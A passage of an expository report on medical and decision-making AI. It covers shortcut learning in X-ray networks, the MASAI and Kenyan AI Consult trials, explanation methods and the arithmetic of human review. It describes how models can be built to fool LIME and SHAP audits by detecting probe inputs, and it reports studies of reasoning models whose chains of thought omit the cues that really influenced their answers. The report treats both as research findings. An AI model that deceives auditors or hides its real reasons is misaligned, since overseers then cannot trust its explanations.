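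The service has revised the formula in other ways, according to monitoring by NHS Blood and Transplant. It updated the estimates behind the score on 4 October 2022, and on 23 May 2023 it set the factor for whether a patient was in hospital to zero for patients without cancer. These changes alter the estimates but not the period over which the formula counts benefit. In a 2021 paper on the update, NHS Blood and Transplant reported "some unexpected results", which led its statisticians to examine how the choice of registration year for the baseline affected the model. The people who maintained the formula could not fully predict how new data would affect it.

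In PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025), patient groups told a review of the National Liver Offering Scheme that its calculation was complex and "somewhat abstract", and that the weight of each variable was unclear. They asked for peer review of the formula, a clearer presentation and a continuing role for patients in monitoring it.

The service could meet part of that request with a table of scores for patients who differ only in age, which anyone with the formula and enough statistical skill can calculate. But nobody can work out from the formula alone how many young patients miss out on a liver, because that depends on who else is waiting when each liver becomes available. To show that, the service would have to publish how long similarly ill patients in each age group wait for an offer and how many die before receiving one.

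## Reading medical images and advising clinicians: hidden cues and trial evidence

NHS Blood and Transplant chose every fact that goes into its liver score. Developers of a deep network that reads X-rays instead supply images with labels such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", and training determines which features of the images affect its output.

### How a network learns the wrong cue

The network takes an X-ray as a grid of brightness values and outputs a probability of pneumonia. The training software compares that probability with the image's label and adjusts millions of weights slightly to reduce the error. Over thousands of images, the weights come to favour any pattern that separates the two labels. This procedure does not distinguish a cloudy patch of lung from a letter in the corner of the picture. Researchers call a cue a shortcut if it predicts the label in the training data but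 is not a sign of the disease.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) showed how much a shortcut can inflate a test result. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from a network in Indiana. Most of Mount Sinai's images showed inpatients too ill to walk to the radiology department, and possible cases there were also more readily labelled as pneumonia.

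A network trained to detect pneumonia in images from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from those two sources, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. Its AUROC was only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH. The combined figure of 0.931 is higher than both because, in about three-quarters of the pairs that the AUROC compares, the patient with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and the one without it from the NIH, so recognising the hospital was enough to rank them correctly. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861.

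A second network identified the source hospital of more than 99.9% of Mount Sinai and NIH images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right. But covering the token would not have solved the problem. When the researchers divided 100 NIH images into 49 regions each, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty.

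To check that the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, Zech and colleagues built artificial groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall rate at 5% and changed only how the cases were divided:

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai and NIH | AUROC at the same hospitals | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 5% | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.90 | 0.64 |

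The easier it was to predict the diagnosis from the hospital alone, the better the network seemed to perform, but its performance on the Indiana data did not improve. It is less certain that its performance there got worse, because the Indiana data included only 39 cases of pneumonia.

Training on one hospital's images does not remove the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network told ward patients from emergency patients without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41% compared with 33%). The emergency department used scanners from a different manufacturer and stored its images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images afterwards.

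### COVID-19, race and newer models

Early in the pandemic, many developers took their COVID-19 images from one collection and their healthy images from another. This is the most extreme version of the Mount Sinai problem, because a model can label every image correctly by recognising its source. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that such models relied on confounding cues and that their AUROC fell from above 0.99 to below 0.8 at new hospitals.

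Zech and colleagues also warn that a model can pass an external test and still rely on shortcuts, because some shortcuts exist at every hospital. They give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a chest tube. A network that has learned to spot the tube will perform well on records from any hospital, but in an emergency department it could miss untreated patients, who are the ones who need a diagnosis.

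A network can also pick up cues that no radiologist knows about. In *Reading Race*, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) trained networks to predict patients' recorded race from medical images. In the published version (Gichoya et al., 2022), the AUROC was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms. Body mass index and breast density predicted race far less well, and the researchers could not find which feature the networks used. If race predicts the label in the training data, a diagnostic network could use it even though nobody entered it, much as an insurer's model can use postcodes. The study did not show that diagnostic networks do this.

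Newer designs have not eliminated the problem. The 2025 paper *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* states that shortcut learning is not limited to particular types of network and that more data does not necessarily help. It bases this on earlier studies, so it does not show how often the latest models take shortcuts. It recommends better-labelled, less biased data and offers free software for checking images before training. Some evidence suggests that careful selection works. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested four COVID-19 image collections for differences in sharpness and contrast. It found them in COVIDx, which computer scientists assembled, but not in the three collections that medical professionals curated.

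### The final MASAI results

Sweden's MASAI trial of breast screening is the best evidence that a neural network can be useful even though nobody can fully explain it. Its final results include data on interval cancers, which appear between screenings.

Researchers led by Lund University randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups and left 19 out of the analysis. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, commercial software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The software also marked suspicious areas. Its developers had trained and tested it on more than 200,000 scans, according to The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity*.

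Gommers, Hernstrom and colleagues (2026) published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The Swedish Cancer Society, the country's regional cancer centres and the Swedish government funded the work. The table combines the interval cancer rates in HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) with the reported sensitivity. The detection rates in the first row follow from those figures:

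| | With AI support | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

AI support also reduced the number of readings by 44%. Reading every mammogram once instead of twice would reduce it by 50%, so the procedure eliminated most second readings.

The researchers designed the trial to check that AI support did not lead to substantially more interval cancers, and it did not. They cannot yet say whether it leads to fewer. The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers in the group with AI support and 93 in the group without it. These results are compatible with AI support leading to anything from a third fewer interval cancers to almost a fifth more.

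AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women but prevented only about 0.2 interval cancers per 1,000. Most of the additional cancers would therefore not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Some would have grown, and finding them early may help. Others, which count equally towards sensitivity, might never have made the woman ill, and treating those would do only harm.

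Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* emphasises that fewer of the interval cancers were advanced or aggressive. AusDoc reports 21% fewer large tumours and 27% fewer cancers of subtypes other than luminal A, which tends to grow slowly. These results are encouraging, but they are based on small subgroups of an already small number of cancers. The trial was too small and too short to show whether AI support prevents deaths. It does show that a screening programme can save much of its radiologists' time without obvious harm, which matters where radiologists are scarce.

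### A language-model adviser in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a supervised internship, see most of the patients. In early 2025 Penda introduced AI Consult, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the officers' work.

When an officer finishes typing the patient's history, diagnosis or prescription, the software sends the model the notes and a summary of local guidelines. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concern, and yellow lets the officer choose whether to read the advice. Red opens a warning that the officer must acknowledge but may overrule.

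Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Penda had randomly divided the clinicians within each clinic into these two groups. OpenAI funded the study, and its employees helped analyse and write up the results. OpenAI also selected the 108 doctors who reviewed notes from 5,666 of the visits. The doctors did not know which clinicians had used the tool.

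The reviewers found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with AI Consult. Error rates were high in both groups. The published figures imply that reviewers found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it.

However, the reviewers judged only the notes from each visit. A tool that repeatedly prompts clinicians for missing details will lead to fuller notes, and a clinician who gives good advice without writing it down will seem to have made an error. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without. Pairs of reviewers also agreed on whether a visit contained an error only modestly more often than expected by chance.

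Patients' reports showed no clear benefit. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference was not significant, and Penda had no answer from about 60% of patients. Such reports are also a poor measure of good care. Patients who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek help elsewhere than those who had received only appropriate ones (7.9% compared with 12.3%).

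The results also depended on how Penda managed the software's use. The software checked the control group's notes too, but hid its warnings from those clinicians. In the first month, clinicians who could see the warnings left almost as many problems uncorrected as the control group did. Penda then made the software faster, coached the clinicians and showed them how they ranked against colleagues. By the end, 20% of visits in the AI group finished with an unresolved red warning, compared with 40% in the control group.

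### The randomised trial that followed

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a larger test of patient outcomes, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026). They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. Most of the researchers came from the Kenya Medical Research Institute–Wellcome Trust programme and the University of Birmingham. Three worked for Penda and none for OpenAI. Birmingham's experts had support from Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Research, according to the university's article *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

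An expert panel decided whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. After adjustment for the clinic and the clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult. The adjustment can reverse the direction of the difference because some clinics contributed far more patients to one group than to the other. Either difference could be due to chance. The researchers estimate that the tool's true effect lies between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

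As in the earlier study, the notes improved, with clinicians who had the tool more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. Experts also reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 92% safe and appropriate and 4% at least somewhat unsafe. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of these cases and partly in 57%, and the experts considered 72% of the clinicians' responses unjustified. The tool might therefore have helped more patients if clinicians had followed its advice more often, although they would also have had to recognise the unsafe warnings.

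Michigan Public (2026) describes a case that the main measure could have missed. Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, heard an unusual sound in an infant's heart and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a congenital defect. She credits AI Consult and says she would have sent the child home on any other day. An untreated heart defect may not cause a crisis within 14 days, and such cases are rare. The researchers estimate that detecting a modest effect on deaths and hospital stays would take more than 100,000 patients. One story cannot show how often the tool catches a serious illness or sends a healthy child to a specialist.

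The model cost about four cents per patient to run, so even a small benefit would justify that expense. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient. These figures leave out the cost of building the software and training the staff.

### London's case for trials over explanations

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that evidence from testing should matter more in medicine than the ability to explain a model. People expect experts to give reasons. London replied that engineers can show why a bridge will hold because they understand the relevant causes very well, but that doctors often lack this understanding. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still do not know exactly why lithium stabilises mood.

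Convincing explanations have also led doctors to harm patients. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies on the theory that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed the theory was wrong. Researchers expected high doses of beta-carotene to protect people at high risk of lung cancer, but they stopped one trial early because people taking the supplements developed cancer and died at higher rates than people who were not taking them.

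London therefore rejects any general rule that hospitals must prefer a model they can interpret to a more accurate one, since less accurate models lead to more missed diagnoses and unnecessary tests. He argues instead that developers should test a system on data from varied places, then compare it with current practice in trials that measure outcomes patients care about. Regulators should allow it only for the specific tasks it was tested on, and hospitals should keep checking it afterwards. MASAI comes close to meeting this standard for Swedish breast screening. AI Consult has had the right kind of trial but has not yet been shown to benefit patients, and Epic's first sepsis model fell far short.

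The pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low-risk is a difficult case for London. He blames the proposed use of the model, not its prediction. But researchers noticed the danger by reading a rule, whereas a trial would have revealed it by sending asthma patients home. Even if reading a model can't show that using it benefits patients, it can prevent a dangerous trial. London would reply that people who can read a model may trust it too much, because a plausible pattern need not be causal.

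### How far software resembles a drug

An AI tool can change during or after a trial, whereas a lithium tablet has the same ingredients every year. Penda rewrote AI Consult's instructions and code during the first month of its study, and the later trial used the May 2025 release of GPT-4o. Agweyu and colleagues describe their result as a benchmark for its time. A clinic that switches to a newer model may get a better one, but the trial did not test that model. If the clinic keeps the old version, its patients and guidelines will still change, just as bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic whose ingredients stay the same. Regulators therefore have to decide which software updates require new evidence.

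Results also transfer less easily between places, because scanners and record-keeping vary more from one hospital to another than human bodies do. MASAI compared AI support with reading by two radiologists. American clinics usually use one, so they could not expect the same reduction in reading work. Results depend on who uses the system, too. After a 2026 randomised study of language models as medical assistants for the public, UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* advised patients not to use publicly available models for diagnosis or for deciding how urgently they need care. The Kenyan trial does not contradict that advice, because trained clinicians examined the patients.

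Knowing how a model works helps to predict where it will fail. Someone who knows that a network relies on Mount Sinai's metal tokens can expect trouble at a hospital without them, while even a perfect trial at Mount Sinai would not reveal this problem. Supporters of London's position can answer that a hospital can cheaply test the network before using it on a patient, by running it on thousands of the hospital's own old images with known diagnoses. No such test exists for drugs. It would catch most local failures, though not reliance on a shortcut such as the chest tube, which also appears in the old images.

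A good average can also hide harm to a minority. Imagine a trial about the size of MASAI, with 53,000 women in each group, in which the software helps most women but misses more cancers in one-tenth of them:

| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Majority (90%) | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Minority (10%) | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| All women | 1.8 | 1.53 |

Overall, interval cancers would fall by 15%, but in the minority they would rise by half. That group would have only about 14 interval cancers with AI and 10 without, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time. The researchers would probably report a success and find no clear evidence of harm. In MASAI itself, the gain in sensitivity was consistent across age groups and levels of breast density, according to epocrates. But researchers can check only the groups they record.

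Drug trials have the same weakness, and inspecting the network would probably not reveal the harmed group either. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias against Black patients by comparing risk scores with patients' health. A screening programme could similarly collect several hundred mammograms from minority women with confirmed cancer and count how many the software scores as low-risk. This would not show how radiologists respond to the scores, but it would be much faster than another trial.

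Critics also object that a model's benefit depends on what clinicians do with its output, so a slightly less accurate model that they understand might lead to better care. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can make clinicians and software more accurate together. This could be tested by London's own standard. AI Consult already gives a reason with each warning, so Penda could show the reasons to a random half of its clinicians and only the colour and suggested action to the rest, then compare their patients' outcomes.

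## Methods for explaining a decision and how far they can be trusted

The same language model that raises the warnings in AI Consult also writes the reasons that the tool shows to clinicians in Nairobi. Most other explanations come from a separate program run on a trained model. For one person's case, the program lists how much each input contributed to the result, gives a change that would have altered the result, or produces a heat map.

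### Dividing a prediction among its inputs

SHAP, one of the most common programs for feature attribution, calculates Shapley values. In game theory, these values divide a team's winnings among its players. In SHAP, the players are the inputs, and the winnings are the difference between the prediction for one person and the average prediction.

Suppose a model predicts days of nursing-home care from age and mobility alone. Its average prediction is 20 days, and it predicts 14 for a man who has had a hip operation. To find the effect of his age alone, SHAP keeps his age, fills in other patients' mobility scores and averages the predictions, which gives 18. Keeping only his mobility gives 15. Each input's contribution depends on which one SHAP adds first, so it averages over both orders:

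| | Age | Mobility |
|---|---|---|
| Age added first | 18 − 20 = −2 | 14 − 18 = −4 |
| Mobility added first | 14 − 15 = −1 | 15 − 20 = −5 |
| Average | −1.5 | −4.5 |

The two contributions add up to −6, the whole gap between 14 and 20. For a model with p inputs, the contribution of input j is

φⱼ = Σ over S of [|S|! × (p − |S| − 1)! / p!] × [v(S and j) − v(S)]

where S is any set of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in it, and v(S) is the average prediction when only those inputs keep the person's own values. With 30 inputs there are more than 500 million such sets, so SHAP often works from a sample.

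A contribution of −4.5 days means that the model predicts a shorter stay for someone as mobile as this man, not that his mobility will make him recover faster or that physiotherapy would shorten his stay. If insurers used to stop paying as soon as patients could walk to the bathroom, a model trained on those stays would give mobility a large negative contribution even if the patients still needed a lot of care. *To explain or not to explain?*, a review of medical decision software, warns that clinicians may mistake such associations for causes.

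LIME, another attribution program, makes many slightly altered copies of a case and runs the model on them. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, giving the most influence to the copies closest to the original case, and presents the weights as the explanation. Neither program needs access to the model's internal workings, which makes both attractive to a regulator dealing with a secretive company.

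### What would have changed the result

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have produced a different result. In the main example in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), a bank tells an applicant who earns £30,000 that it would have approved the loan if they had earned £45,000. A program finds such explanations by searching for cases that are close to the applicant's but get a different score. The paper proposes them to help people understand a decision, contest it or do better next time without the company disclosing its model, whether or not the law gives them a right to an explanation.

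Elena Marku's visa score was 0.20, above the 0.08 threshold for close examination. If she had travelled abroad before, her score would have been 0.05. If she had lived in a city with few recorded overstays, it would have been 0.076. Either change would have put her below the threshold, but being over 30 would have lowered her score only to 0.083. Telling her that previous travel would have helped is of little use if she cannot get a visa. The statement about her city is much more useful, because it gives her something to challenge on appeal. Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several such counterfactuals, because the smallest change may involve something the person cannot alter.

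A correct counterfactual for the family refused public housing would have to mention both its assets and its other home, because changing only one would not reverse the refusal.

But a counterfactual describes only the model, so Marku cannot learn from it whether the officer would have given her a visa if the software had not flagged her. It also holds everything else constant, while a person who raises their income by £15,000 has probably changed jobs, and a short time in a job may count against them in the bank's model. If the bank retrains the model before they reapply, the counterfactual may no longer be true.

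### Heat maps on images

Programs such as Grad-CAM colour the regions of an X-ray that most influenced a network's output for one possible diagnosis. A list of every pixel's contribution would not help a doctor.

AuntMinnie's *Solving the 'black box'*, a radiology trade article, reports a test that compared seven such methods with human readers on chest X-rays. Grad-CAM located disease best of the seven, but its overlap with the correct area was on average 24% worse than the human benchmark. The gap was largest for abnormalities that were small or had complex shapes.

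If a heat map highlights the wrong place, the network may have used an irrelevant cue, or the map may misrepresent what the network used. A doctor cannot tell which by looking at the map. A map that highlights the right place can also be uninformative. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives the example of a dog photograph for which the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same. Similarly, a bright patch over a lung shows which area the network used, but not whether it responded to fluid, a rib or a chest tube.

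### Models built to deceive explanation tools

SHAP and LIME both run the model on invented cases, and a dishonest company could exploit this. LIME might add random noise to every fact about a person, and SHAP might combine one person's age with another's work history. Many of the results look unlike any real person. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, trained a classifier to recognise these invented cases, then used it to switch between two rules:

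e(x) = f(x) if x looks like a real case, and ψ(x) otherwise

Here f is the biased rule that the company wants to use, and ψ is a harmless one for the explanation tools to find.

They tested the trick on data about 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida, 1,994 American communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. The biased rule used only race in the first two datasets and only gender in the third. The table gives the share of cases in which the trick moved the explanation away from race or gender when ψ used a single harmless input:

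| | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100% | 84% |
| Communities | 100% | 100% |
| Loan applicants | 91% | 85% |

The models disguised to deceive SHAP made the same decisions as the biased rule in only 75% to 91% of real cases, because the classifier sometimes misclassified real people as invented ones. The models disguised to deceive LIME matched the rule in every real case. Researchers have since proposed defences, such as *SHLIME* (2025).

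The experiment shows that the trick is possible, but not that any insurer or authority has used it. The trick works only on an auditor who relies on the explanations, because the real decisions remain biased. An auditor with a list of the defendants and their results would see that the model rated almost all the Black defendants as high-risk and almost nobody else.

### Honest attributions that mislead

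An attribution can also mislead when nobody is trying to deceive. Consider two models that predict days of care from mobility alone:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | 20 | 20 |
| Prediction for this patient | 14 | 14 |
| Shapley value for mobility | −6 | −6 |
| Prediction if she were slightly more mobile | 13 | 15 |

The Shapley value is −6 in both cases because it must account for the whole gap between 14 and 20, so it does not show whether greater mobility would shorten or lengthen the predicted stay.

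Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this problem is general. Their theorem covers methods with two properties. Completeness means that the contributions add up to the gap between the prediction and the average. Linearity means that if a model simply adds up separate effects, each input gets the contribution it would have had on its own. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks. Suppose somebody uses the contributions from such a method to test whether raising an input would raise the output. If the model could be any of a flexible class, such as neural networks, then in the worst case

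specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A test that detects 80% of the models whose output would rise could correctly rule out at most 20% of the models whose output would not. Random guessing would do as well.

A worst case may not be typical, so the researchers also tested the methods on neural networks trained on five tables of data and three sets of images. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and other methods based only on small changes to the inputs sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method clearly beat guessing on the images. The theorem does not apply to linear models, so attributions would be reliable for the sum that produces Marku's score. But *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attribution can fail even for very simple functions when inputs are correlated, as age and mobility usually are. It recommends assigning a single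 contribution to each group of related inputs.

A more direct method is to change the input and run the model again. Suppose the output never changes faster than the input, and an auditor wants to know whether changing an input by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. By Bilodeau and colleagues' formula, five runs at random points would detect such an effect about nine times in ten. Checking ten inputs together takes roughly 20,000 runs, and the number grows exponentially with each added input. For a visa score, 20,000 runs is still feasible, provided the authority lets the auditor run the model.

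### Whether explanations help clinicians notice mistakes

Even an accurate explanation is useful only if it helps the reader make a better decision. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each participant read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

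Participants assessed two patients without AI and six with it. For three of the six, the predictions came from a reasonably accurate model, and for the other three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model, for example, gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly chose half the participants to see heat maps as well. Without AI, participants were right 73.0% of the time. With it, their accuracy was:

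| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The heat maps recovered about two of the 11 percentage points that participants lost to the biased model, a difference that was not statistically significant. The true effect could be anything from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, and even that gain would leave participants worse off than with no AI.

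The maps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. This was a warning, but two-thirds of the participants did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patient demographics, as AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports, so they had little reason to look for it. Better training might help. The participants were answering a survey, and might have been more careful with real patients.

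Other studies find small benefits or do not test for harm. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw a heat map, but the second increase was not significant. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports better decisions with explanations, but the participants received only correct advice, so the study cannot show whether explanations help people reject bad advice or make bad advice more persuasive.

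### Readable models or better tests

Rudin argues that, for high-stakes decisions, developers should build models that people can read instead of trying to explain opaque ones. If an explanation matched a model in every case, it could replace the model. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and one that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong about one person in ten. Even when an explanation predicts the model's result correctly, it may misstate how the model reached it. For example, a rule based on race could closely imitate a model that uses only age and criminal record, because these are correlated with race.

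Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again, based on more than 130 factors. A machine-learned list of three rules performs about as well on data from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. Using fewer factors also reduces the chance of data-entry errors. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain an error, compared with 3% of forms with three.

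For tables of meaningful facts, such as ages, diagnoses and incomes, the evidence mostly supports Rudin's view that readable models can be as accurate as opaque ones, though many people in the field assume otherwise. She reports that readable models matched opaque ones in a 2018 credit-scoring competition. When she helped to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1%, and the team gained more from being able to interpret the results and correct the data. She suggests that this is because many different models usually fit a limited amount of data about equally well, and a large enough collection of good models probably includes a simple one.

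That argument makes an accurate readable model likely but does not guarantee one. The neural network in the 1990s pneumonia study and the boosted trees in Epic's second sepsis model both did better than logistic regression, although training on local patients may explain some of Epic's improvement. A hospital should therefore measure how much accuracy it would lose by using a readable model.

Rudin accepts that deep networks have a large advantage with images. She and her colleagues built a network that classifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of earlier ones, such as a typical sparrow's head. It was about as accurate as the network they had adapted. This is promising, but it is weak evidence about mammograms. The network also learns its own measure of similarity, so a radiologist could see which two patches it matched but not why. Before replacing the network in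 the MASAI trial with a readable one, a screening programme would have to show that the readable network found as many cancers.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, share Rudin's distrust of explanations added afterwards, but their remedy is for hospitals to rely on rigorous testing, both where developers built the model and elsewhere. They caution against requiring explainability for clinical use. Like London's argument for trials, their approach would let a hospital use an opaque model that performs well.

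The two positions conflict only when the readable model is less accurate. Otherwise, a hospital can both use the readable model and test it. Rudin proposes requiring anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate readable alternatives are, which would help identify the difficult cases. A company might not try very hard to build a good alternative, but a regulator or competitor could embarrass it by building a better one.

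### When a language model gives its reasons

A language model is trained on many examples of how people justify refusing a claim, so it can write a convincing justification whether or not the facts it cites affected its answer. Reasoning models write out a series of steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. These steps can affect the answer because they become part of the model's input. But other parts of the input can also affect the answer without appearing in the steps.

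Researchers can test whether a model's explanation leaves out something that influenced its answer by planting a cue. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, added cues to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases in which a cue influenced the answer. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 described the cue's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. R1 still omitted a known influence in about four cases out of ten.

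The omissions also follow a pattern. In *Lie to Me* (2026), Cornish and Rogers gave 445 logic puzzles with hints to R1. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. An official who tested a system only with harmful hints could easily conclude that its explanations were complete.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary test questions, without planted cues. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two opposite questions and justifies it differently each time. For example, it might answer "yes" both when asked whether Mr Jones needs more care than Mrs Smith and when asked whether she needs more than he does. Reasoning models were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines the gap between a model's reasoning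 text and its final answer, which may be all that an official sees.

These percentages come from particular models and tasks, so they do not give the error rate of a current claims system, but an insurer could test its own system. Suppose a language model recommends ending a patient's nursing-home stay, and its explanation is that she can walk 50 metres. Her file also contains a predicted discharge date. The insurer could remove the date from 200 such files and run the model again. If many recommendations changed, the date had influenced them, even if no explanation mentioned it. If changing the walking distance in the same files made no difference, the distance was not the real reason. The insurer should also run the unaltered files twice to see how many recommendations change anyway, because a language model can give different answers to the same question.

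### What to provide for an appeal, an audit or a repair

*The regulation of artificial intelligence for health in Brazil* suggests that an explanation should cover the main factors in a decision, the factors that determined the result, or the reasons why results differ. Which of these is useful depends on what somebody needs to do next.

A patient whose nursing-home coverage is ending may have only two days to prepare an appeal. She needs the facts the insurer used about her, with the page of the record each one came from, so she can correct them. She also needs to know every criterion she failed and which changes would reverse the decision. If a prediction determined when the insurer reviewed her case, the notice should give the prediction and its usual error. Telling her that mobility contributed −4.5 days to the prediction gives her nothing to dispute unless she also sees her mobility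 score. She could then point out, for example, that the therapist recorded it on an unusually good day.

An auditor needs records of thousands of cases. These should include the inputs, the software's output, the human decision and, where possible, what happened afterwards. They should also include enough information about ethnicity, sex and age to compare groups. The auditor must also be able to run the same version of the model on altered cases.

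To repair a system, an engineer has to reproduce the faulty result, which requires the exact inputs and the version of the model that produced it. The engineer also needs to know what the model was trained to predict and where the training data came from, since the fault may lie there. Attributions and heat maps are more useful for repair, because an engineer can test the clues they give. The highlighted bones did not stop the biased pneumonia model from misleading clinicians, but they would give a developer good reason to compare its scores for older and younger patients with equally clear lungs.

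## What human reviewers correct and what they miss

Like patients, auditors and engineers, the officials and doctors who can overrule a system need to know whether its output is right. Medicare requires a clinician to review every refusal in the WISeR pilot, and the Home Office says trained caseworkers make all asylum decisions. Such rules depend on reviewers noticing most wrong outputs and leaving the correct ones alone.

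### How review can add errors

Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 of them are wrong. A reviewer corrects 30 of the wrong ones but also overturns 45 correct ones:

| | Recommendation wrong | Recommendation correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer accepts | 70 | 855 | 925 |
| Reviewer overturns | 30 | 45 | 75 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The errors rise from 100 to 115, although she caught nearly a third of the system's mistakes and accepted 95% of its correct recommendations. In a yes-or-no decision, every override either removes an error or adds one, so review reduces errors only if more than half of the overrides are right. Here 40% are. If a share e of the recommendations is wrong, and the reviewer overturns a share c of the wrong ones and a share f of the correct ones, errors fall only if

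c × e > f × (1 − e)

The same reviewer would do more harm if the system were more accurate. If only 20 of the 1,000 recommendations were wrong and her habits stayed the same, she would correct 6 errors and introduce 49 new ones, raising the total from 20 to 63.

This count treats all errors as equally bad. In the first example, review would still be worthwhile if the errors it removed were, on average, more than 1.5 times as harmful as those it added. A reviewer who sees only proposed refusals, as in WISeR, can add errors only by approving care that should have been refused, which costs Medicare money but does not deny anyone care.

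A reviewer usually needs information that the system lacks, such as what a patient says on the telephone, to improve on it. She also needs time to use that information, authority to disagree, and an employer who does not penalise her for doing so. Several of the systems in earlier sections do not meet all these conditions. Cigna's doctors reportedly had almost no time to look beyond the codes, officials using the GPS-tag tool apparently lack the authority to go outside its usual options, and naviHealth's staff reportedly risked discipline for departing from the predictions.

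### Radiologists who follow wrong advice

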